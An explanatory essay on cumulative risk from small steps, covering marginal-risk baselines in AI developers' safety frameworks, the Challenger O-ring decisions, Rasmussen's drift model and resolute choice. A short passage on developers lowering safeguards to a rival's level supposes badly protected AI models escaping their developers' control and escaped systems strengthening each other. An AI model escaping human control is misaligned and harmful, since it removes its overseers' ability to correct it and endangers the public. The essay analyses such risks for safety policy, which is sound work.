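Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident. Over several years its managers propose fifty changes, each of which would add 0.2 percentage points to that chance. The safety office approves any change that adds less than 0.5 points.

| Change | Points it adds | Passes the 0.5-point test? | Points added since the start | Within 2 points of the start? |
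|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | yes |
| 10th | 0.2 | yes | 2.0 | yes |
| 11th | 0.2 | yes | 2.2 | no |
| 50th | 0.2 | yes | 10.0 | no |

The office approves all fifty, and the yearly risk of an accident rises from 1% to 11%. Over a decade, the chance of at least one rises from about 10% to 69%. A limit of 2 percentage points above the original plant's risk would have stopped the managers at the eleventh change.

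A stricter marginal test wouldn't solve this. If the office lowered its limit to 0.15 points, the managers could split each change in half and get all hundred halves approved. In the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, the machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger argues that an AI developer can pass any marginal test without slowing down by taking smaller steps. He mentions limiting how fast risk increases as an alternative, though he hasn't seen anyone propose it. Such a limit would slow the growth in total risk but wouldn't stop it.

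Measuring from the current state is sound, as the summation argument showed. The safety office's mistake is to treat any increase under 0.5 points as negligible. Suppose an accident costs 1,000, so that each change adds 2 a year in expected losses. The office should refuse even the first change if each saves 1 a year, but approve all fifty if each saves 3, because together they would save 150 a year and add 100 in expected losses. In the second case, the 2-point limit would block forty worthwhile changes. The limit is therefore most useful where people can't reliably value each step or won't bear the losses themselves.

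Comparing the plant with its original state also helps with measurement. If the office's methods can't detect a difference of less than half a point, each change will seem to have no effect, but comparing the fiftieth state with the original would show a ten-point difference. Voorhoeve and Binmore proposed this remedy for the self-torturer.

For any step, the managers can therefore ask whether they would accept it, along with every change already made, if the plant were still at its original baseline and they knew what they know today. Using today's knowledge lets them revise their earlier risk estimates. If new tests show that the first ten changes added only 0.05 points each, the plant has used 0.5 of its 2 points and has room for seven more changes of 0.2. If the tests show that they added 0.4 each, the plant is already 2 points over, and the managers should reverse some of them. And if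 the eleventh change is worth more than the third, they can undo the third to make room for it.

### Baselines that include other AI models

AI developers have to choose a baseline too. Many publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently say which they use, and warns that with post-AI baselines every model can look safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues credit Alaga and Chen with comparing this to the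 frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water heating up.

The industry recognises the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Each model in a series adds too little risk to cross any threshold, but the small increases compound. The Forum adds that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

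How fast the risk grows depends on the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth if developers use existing models as the baseline. That is right if each model may exceed the last by a fixed percentage, as in the rule that let risk grow 117-fold in fifty steps. If each model may add a fixed number of points, risk grows in a straight line, as at the plant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason, which is that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

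The Forum also has reasonable arguments against fixed baselines. A developer that always kept to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful rivals. Risk also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose laboratory equipment becomes so cheap that a terrorist group is twice as likely to make a biological weapon, even without a chatbot's help. A comparison with 2023 would wrongly include that increase in the risk from AI.

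A baseline can exclude AI and still reflect other changes in the world. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into parts and first estimates each part for attackers who have no language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It then estimates how much language models add. Modellers who updated the no-AI estimate each year could compare today's risk with what it would be without AI. The method works differently for scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because these cannot happen without AI and all of their risk is therefore added risk.

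In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still list as an open problem how to conceptualise risk so that different developers' figures are comparable and show how risk accumulates across the industry. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, not a lack of scientific consensus. Comparing each release with existing models can also let the baseline slip. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations of models anyone can download still don't compare them systematically with existing tools. It recommends the most intensive checks for releases that go beyond the best closed models, and standardised checks for releases that only equal them. This makes sense for a single release. But as the best closed models improve, a model that would have needed the most intensive checks one year can need only the standard ones the next.

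### Six developers and a thousand torturers

Suppose six developers each decide whether to relax a safeguard. Relaxing it saves a developer time and money worth 3 units, but the added danger harms each of the six by 1 unit. A developer that relaxes its safeguard therefore gains 2 units, whatever the others do.

| Developers that have relaxed | Result for each that has | Result for each that has not |
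|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 |
| 6 | −3 | – |

Even the last developer to hold out does better by giving in, ending at −3 instead of −5. Yet once all six have relaxed, each is 3 worse off than at the start. Game theorists call this a many-player *prisoner's dilemma*. The summation argument doesn't apply to the six, because each gain of 2 goes to a different developer. A single owner of all six companies would count 3 in benefits and 6 in costs for each relaxation, and would refuse the first one.

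In the game, every relaxation does the same amount of harm. In reality, later ones may do less because the earlier ones have already made disaster likely. A commenter on Krueger's post gives an example with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and any such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The first system built determines the outcome. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.28%.

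Each of the three can truthfully say that, given the other two, its own project adds only 2.88 points. Their three figures sum to 8.64, less than a tenth of the total. Nobody has made a mistake about their own marginal risk, but over nine-tenths of the danger appears in nobody's assessment. (Krueger accepted the point about overlapping risks and amended his post. He had argued that with so few leading developers, each one's marginal risk must be a large share of the total.)

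In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a moral version of the self-torturer puzzle, in which other people make the small increases in pain. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victims end up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

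Parfit thought that each of these *harmless torturers* acts wrongly. In his view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that we don't need a principle about sets. He thought some press must make a noticeable difference, and a torturer who doesn't know which one has to allow for the chance that it is theirs. Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan had not ruled out cases where no single act makes the difference, because there may be no sharp line between being worse off and not. Voorhoeve and Binmore's proof supports Kagan, at least if the frequency of a victim's reports is a good guide to the pain.

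A different objection is that refusing may achieve nothing. If the other 999 torturers will press their buttons anyway, the victims will hardly notice one refusal, and someone who judges acts by the difference they make will ask why that torturer should refuse. Parfit answers that he would otherwise be one of the people who together inflict the agony. But it can be hard to say who those people are. Parfit counts the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, and several groups may fit that description if there are more contributors than the harm requires.

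Kagan's argument carries over easily to risks that add up. If a developer raises the chance of an accident that would kill a million people by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is a thousand lives. His argument doesn't help with the three developers above, since the expected difference each one makes is small compared with the total. Such cases require something like Parfit's principle, and some courts have adopted a version of it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a worker who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

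### Lowering safeguards to a rival's level

Williams and colleagues wrote their policy brief in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. The four baselines they list for AI are human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They are concerned about the last one, and found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks refer to it openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that uses this baseline might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures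 because a competitor has killed more people.

Before a developer can safely do this, it has to be right about three things:

1. The rival's model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards.
2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Developers find the first judgement hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.

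Safeguards are even harder to observe. Companies keep some of them confidential, and testing a finished model may not reveal what its developer did before releasing it. Two companies can get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge other developers' safeguards reliably.

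A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards will think it is allowed to weaken its own safeguards, and competitive pressure gives it a motive to make both mistakes. Even without bias, a developer with an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the three points would be right on all three only about half the time.

The third judgement also requires someone to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase, and whether there is one depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a rival's equally capable model with no safeguards is already available, a second one may add nothing. This holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gets no extra help from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.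 A terrorist might never have heard of the first model or might find it too hard to run, and can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

Accidents are different, because they tend to increase with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard gives one user in a million fatal medical advice. A rival with 10 million users drops the safeguard, and ten people die. If a developer with 100 million users then does the same, another hundred die, just as they would have if the rival had kept its safeguard.

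The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one badly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, assuming the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous. Krueger compares this to a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic, which is no safer if another laboratory is equally careless.

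Williams and colleagues argue that even if developers got all three judgements right every time, standards could still fall in one of two ways. In a *race to the bottom*, one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that developers who measure risk against competitors could weaken standards together. In the slower *boiling frog* version, each company makes a change that adds little risk and is defensible in isolation, and nobody notices the total.

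OpenAI says that if it adjusts its safeguards in this way, it will keep them stronger than the rival's. This helps against a race, because a developer that keeps its promise will stop weakening its safeguards while they are still slightly stronger than the rival's, but only until some company weakens its own further.

The original-baseline test doesn't prevent the slow version if each company applies it separately. Six developers that each stay within 2 points of the original baseline, counting only their own contributions, can together add 12 points. A 2-point limit for the whole industry would allow each of them a third of a point if divided equally, and someone would have to track the total. Williams and colleagues think the slow version is especially plausible where no regulator or other body does this.

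### The case for watching competitors

Safeguards take time and money, and it makes little sense to spend either on a measure that protects nobody. If terrorists can already get everything they need from a rival's model, a company that refuses to help them avoids complicity but doesn't make the public any safer.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that the combined risk from all AI developers is what matters to society. It warns that if a careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

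If this is right, the six-developer game does not describe the careful developer's situation. In the game, a developer that refuses to relax benefits the other five, whereas Anthropic thinks refusing might harm them. Suppose that keeping the careful developer in front benefits each of the six by 2. Its relaxation still harms each of them by 1, so all six are better off if it relaxes, and even a single owner of all the companies would approve.

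But this benefit depends on being ahead of less careful companies, and not every company can be. If all six think they are the careful one and relax their safety measures, none gains a lead over the others, and the added risk from all six remains. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar problem with forecasts, where companies count the risk they expect from competitors and each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. So the argument is only as strong as a company's evidence that it is more careful than its rivals, and those rivals have no reason to trust the company's own judgment of this.

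In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who co-wrote the GovAI brief, discuss the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision dropped a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. They dislike losing the commitment, but Anthropic could already have avoided pausing by arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They think that keeping both the commitment and this exception would have encouraged Anthropic to make that argument even when its contribution was large.

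The revised policy requires regular reports on both overall and marginal risk. Anthropic can therefore say publicly that the industry's total risk is too high even while it goes ahead with a model. If marginal risk is part of its reason for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. The reports at least show total risk alongside marginal risk, but Anthropic still estimates both itself, and outsiders have to review the reports only under narrow conditions.

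## How organisations come to accept a smaller margin

The safety office that approved fifty changes to its plant followed its rule, but an organisation can also loosen the rule itself without anyone proposing it. Something happens that the designers said should never happen. Engineers study it, judge it tolerable and carry on. No accident follows, so the next time it happens they compare it with the previous occasion instead of with the design. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

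She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced it to a failed seal in the right booster rocket.

### The O-ring decisions, 1977 to 1986

Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings in every joint kept the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary ring failed. Similar rings sealed the joint between the booster and its nozzle. A layer of putty shielded the rings, and neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch them.

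In a 1977 pressure test, the joints in the shuttle's boosters opened slightly instead of closing, which loosened the rings that sealed them. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA kept the basic joint design but used larger rings and thicker shims, and the shuttle began flying in April 1981.

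| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981, 2nd flight | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The secondary ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984, 10th flight | Erosion in two joints | Accepted some erosion on future flights |
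| January 1985, 15th flight | In the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary one | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985, 17th flight | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| December 1985 | A repair team was still testing new designs | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system |

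Staff at Marshall marked the O-ring problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the Challenger accident. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, testified that this was a mistake. When a Thiokol engineer was asked why he had proposed closing an unsolved problem, he said he had been told to.

Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly identified the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical limit, and the next successful flight turned that limit into a precedent.

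The design allowed no erosion of the rings. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so NASA would now accept erosion of up to 0.090 inches, a margin of about 5%. Mulloy later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, because in other tests a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing and the worst erosion in a joint between segments was 0.053 inches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this kind of reasoning in an appendix to its report. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

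The nozzle ring that lost 0.171 inches in April 1985 had eroded nearly twice as much as the calculation allowed. NASA and Thiokol explained that the putty in the joint could hide a bad seal when they tested it with air at 100 pounds per square inch. They raised the pressure to 200, which would blow through the putty and expose a bad seal. This was a sensible change to the test, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the erosion analysis had failed for one type of joint, it was suspect for the other as well.

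The stronger check also blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes focused hot gas onto the rings. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% when engineers checked at 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. NASA and Thiokol both knew about the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because it showed that the rings could seal.

### The night before the launch

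In a launch, the rubber ring had a fraction of a second to seal the joint, and cold slowed it by stiffening the rubber. Thiokol measured this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates apart as the joint would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

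On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. Its management then reversed the advice, though its engineers continued to object. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision to launch knew about neither the original advice nor the engineers' continuing objections.

The 53°F limit was the temperature of the January 1985 flight, which had come back with some of the worst damage yet. So even the people who tried to stop the launch based their limit on a flight whose damage NASA had already accepted.

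That night the managers compared only the flights that had damaged rings. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no visible pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. *Challenger*'s joint was at 31°F, colder than on any of the earlier flights.

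### Whether anybody broke the rules

Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. A shuttle flew with eroded O-rings and returned safely, and people concluded that the next flight was less risky. The Commission likewise thought NASA had accepted growing risks because it "got away with it last time".

Vaughan started with a similar view. She was looking for an example of organisational misconduct, and the accident seemed to be one. Then she checked the three most controversial "rule violations" against NASA's own procedures and found that the rules allowed all of them. The words "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle components, because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. More than 700 parts had the same danger rating as the booster joint. A waiver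 was a formal document that followed an extra review. The engineers who opposed the last launch had helped write the analyses that justified the earlier ones. She concluded that the accident was a mistake made by people following the rules.

She also thinks that hindsight distorted the Commission's choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion the day before the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

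Vaughan's evidence about the rules is strong, but she seems to explain away too much. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers of a catastrophe. Vaughan treats "catastrophe" as a routine label from NASA's classification of failures. But in the same memo, as the Commission quotes it, Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as a label. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her account, complaining that she made them sound like puppets.

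The procedure also failed to bring the problem to the people who could have grounded the shuttle. The Commission found no mention of the launch constraint or the waivers in any of the briefing documents for the pre-flight reviews. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. By the top-level review, it had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. Each level of the organisation passed a shorter summary up to the next, so information was lost without anyone having to hide it.

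If she is right, following the rules more strictly would not have saved *Challenger*, because the approved procedure turned each departure into a precedent.

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The design did not allow for foam loss either, but foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster. As *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts, the official inquiry found that NASA had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe.

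The second inquiry does not independently support Vaughan's theory, however, because she worked on its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents.

### Rasmussen's invisible boundary

One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded rings cost very little. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen built a general model from pressures like this one in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

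The possible ways of running a system can be thought of as a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke past the first edge, staff have more work than they can manage past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from the first edge. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures move it towards the third. People also vary what they do from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas, and these variations give everyone many chances to discover what is cheaper and easier.

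An organisation can see when it is running out of money, and its staff know when they are exhausted. The third edge is much harder to see, partly because hazardous systems have several defences, and losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous disturbances a year and three independent defences, each of which fails one time in a hundred. An accident happens only when all three fail at once, about once in 100,000 years. If one defence stops working because staff no longer maintain it, accidents happen about once in 1,000 years. If a second stops working too, they happen about once in ten years. Even then, the plant has a better than one-in-three chance of going a decade without an accident.

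Where the edge lies also depends on what other people have done. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the disaster to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking that different departments made at different times. Each decision-maker was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

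Rasmussen is sceptical of the usual remedies. If engineers widen the margin, people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary only while they last. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. (Comparing every change with the original baseline is a rough way of keeping the boundary in view.) He thinks his approach could also make work more efficient, because operating close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that wears away unpredictably.

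*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's account into a computer simulation, which produced the drift he described. This shows that his assumptions lead to his conclusion, but it can't show how strong the pressures are in real organisations.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

Before its last flight, *Challenger* and the other shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. Suppose every flight has the same independent chance p of ending in one. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this probability to 5%:

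(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record was therefore compatible with a chance of loss of nearly 12% per flight. After n safe flights, the upper bound on that chance is approximately 3/n, which gives 12.5% here. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 safe flights, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Feynman reported that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Twenty-four safe flights could hardly show who was right, since they had a 79% probability if the engineers were right and a 99.98% probability if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. The shuttles flew 135 times in all and two were lost, or about one in 68 flights. At that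 rate, 24 safe flights in a row are 70% likely.

Even this calculation makes the record look better than it was, because it assumes that conditions stay the same, and drift is a change in conditions. Only eight of the 24 flights had used the 200-pound check on both kinds of joint, and eight safe flights leave an upper bound of 31%. No flight had launched with joints colder than 53°F, so the record provided very little evidence about a launch at 31°F. Giving an AI agent harder tasks because it did well on easy ones relies on similarly weak evidence.

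The record was also clean only in that no shuttle had been lost. *Rasmussen and practical drift* notes that the rings had suffered damage on 14 of the 24 flights. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they reveal a rising risk much sooner, provided people still count them as near misses. Once NASA had classified erosion as acceptable, each damaged ring that held seemed to confirm that the rings could withstand it.

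### Experiments on small steps

Psychologists have tested part of this mechanism in the laboratory, namely whether people accept a large departure more readily when it arrives gradually. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had participants approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. Participants earned more by approving high estimates but risked a fine for approving an exaggerated one. Over 16 rounds, the estimates rose to the same inflated level either gradually or in one jump. Participants were about twice as likely to approve the inflated estimates after a gradual rise.

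Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after its investigators found research misconduct, which she denies, in four papers. The 2009 paper was not one of them, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it alone.

In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues had 80 participants advise a partner on how much money a jar contained. In some conditions, participants could profit by exaggerating. When lying benefited the participants themselves, their exaggerations grew over the session. Among the 25 who did the task in a brain scanner, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to lying as they continued. A larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision. The behavioural result is more useful here, because 25 people is a small sample for linking brain activity to behaviour, and amygdala activity can reflect many things besides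 discomfort.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether small steps are especially dangerous. David Welsh and colleagues found in *The Slippery Slope* (2015) that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when it was large from the start. But in all four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had already committed minor corruption. This may be because a single serious act is easier to excuse than a series of acts, each of which needs its own excuse.

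None of these experiments closely resembles the NASA case. The participants who approved inflated estimates may not have noticed the change, whereas NASA's engineers noticed the erosion, measured it to a thousandth of an inch and wrote reports about it. The engineers were also trying to get the right answer, not to profit from an error. The experiments make it plausible that gradual change dulls people's reactions to other people's misconduct, and perhaps to their own, but the evidence for normalisation among honest engineers comes mostly from the accident histories.

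### Whether drift is visible only afterwards

The obvious weakness of accident histories is that people write them after accidents. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that there may be as many departures from procedure before safe outcomes as before accidents. Rasmussen says that practically nobody follows instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by following the rules. An investigator who looks for a violation will therefore find one.

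Studying only accidents can make drift look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 plants have drifted from their procedures, and ten plants have accidents. Even if drift had no effect on safety, there would be a 35% chance that all ten accidents happened at plants that had drifted. Rasmussen's examples, which include Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often. To find that out, someone would also have to study organisations that drifted and had no accident.

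Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and argues that the usual result is a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. *Rasmussen and practical drift* replies that drift includes changes in people's perceptions of risk and their priorities, as well as departures from procedure. This is true, but it does not answer Hollnagel, because those changes could also be for the better.

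The documents written before the accident are a better answer, because the people who wrote them did not have hindsight. In 1984 George Morefield, an engineer who knew the similar joint on the Titan rocket, told Mulloy that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. In 1985 Boisjoly described how a joint might fail and kill the crew. Thiokol had named cold as a factor eleven months before the launch. But hindsight does make these warnings stand out. The shuttle had about 60,000 parts and many anomalies, and NASA could not have stopped flying for every anomaly. According to Vaughan, NASA often delayed launches for safety reasons, and the same booster engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had earlier caused a two-month delay.

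So some relaxations are sound, and an organisation needs a way to recognise them before it knows the outcome. One sign of learning is that the relaxation follows a rule people could have written down in advance. NASA came close to having such a rule in 1984, when it accepted erosion because its analysis showed a maximum of 0.090 inches. When a ring lost 0.171 inches, NASA should have stopped relying on that analysis for both kinds of joint.

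The Commission found that Thiokol's newer model put the maximum at 0.070 inches, and that the presentation at the next top-level review did not mention that the damaged ring had far exceeded it. The standard had been loosened after reassuring results but was not tightened after an alarming one. An organisation can check for this pattern before anything goes wrong by listing its last ten surprises and seeing whether any led to a stricter limit.

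## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan when the next step looks better

An organisation that sets a limit has to keep to it when it becomes inconvenient. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F but withdrew the advice within a day. In the example with two safeguards and two meetings, a resolute manager ranks whole plans at the start and adopts the best one, which is to relax one safeguard and keep the other (worth 10). When the deadline makes her want to relax the second safeguard too, she treats the plan as a reason that outweighs this preference. She reconsiders only if something has changed that the plan did not allow for, which excludes a deadline she foresaw.

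In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, Edward McClennen (1993) calls the principle she has to give up *separability*. It requires an agent at any point in a decision tree to choose as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem and she had come to it fresh. Suppose the company replaces the manager just before the second meeting with someone who has the same preferences and the same deadline. The newcomer relaxes the second safeguard. Separability requires the original manager to do so too, because it treats her earlier plan as irrelevant. McClennen thinks the plan is relevant, so she may choose differently from the newcomer, who never made one.

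People who accept separability can still care about the distant future, but they have to treat their future selves rather like strangers, whose behaviour they can predict and work around but not direct. The manager could keep both safeguards and get 0, or pay someone 3 to hold the key to the second safeguard and get 7. McClennen calls such arrangements second best, because resoluteness would give her 10.

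McClennen limits his claim about resoluteness to people who remain able to keep to a plan but reason their way out of it. If the sirens' song would overpower Ulysses, he still needs the ropes.

As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains, he also wants the plan to be defensible to the person who carries it out, both when she makes it and when she acts on it. The manager's plan meets this requirement. Suppose that under the deadline she most wants both safeguards off, then one off, then none. If she were someone who gives in, she would have foreseen this at the first meeting and kept both on. Being resolute therefore gets her one safeguard off instead of none, which she prefers even under the deadline.

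### Finding a plan for the self-torturer

Quinn's self-torturer can't begin this way, because his preferences run in a circle and leave him with no best plan to adopt.

Foresight alone can give him a stopping point, but an arbitrary one. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings when they are less than 300 apart, and the lower when they are 300 or more apart. He reasons backwards from the end of the dial. From any setting between 701 and 999 he would go on to 1000. At 700 he would foresee this and stop, because 1000 is too far away. From 401 to 699 he would go on to 700, so he would stop at 400, and by the same reasoning at 100. Starting from 0, he therefore goes to 100 and stops. But the answer depends on the length of the dial:

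| Last setting on the dial | Where foresight stops him | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100 | $1 million |
| 1100 | 200 | $2 million |
| 1199 | 299 | $2.99 million |
| 1200 | 0 | $0 |

It is hard to believe that adding one setting at the far end, which he would never use, should cost him nearly $3 million.

Under Carlson's rule, the agent chooses the highest setting he prefers to every lower one, which is 299 for all four dials. He could also use Andreou's categories to choose a stopping point. Either way, he needs something other than his preferences between neighbouring settings to choose the plan, and resoluteness to keep to it.

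At 299 he would still rather be at 300. Stopping at 299 is far better than reaching 1000, where giving in every week would take him, but so is stopping at 300. The benefits of resoluteness therefore support having a stopping point and keeping to it, more than they support any particular one. If he moves to 300 because he prefers it, he will have the same reason to move to 301, so this is enough to support Quinn's advice to stick to a reasonable plan.

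### Gauthier's harvest

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier defends something close to resolute choice with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Suppose each man gains 10 from being helped with his harvest and loses 4 by helping with the other's, so that each gains 6 if both help. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his neighbour has helped him, he is better off by 4 if he doesn't help in return.

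The neighbour can work all this out, and is good at spotting a lie. If the farmer always does whatever has the best consequences from that moment on, he cannot sincerely say that he will return the help, so the neighbour stays at home and both get nothing.

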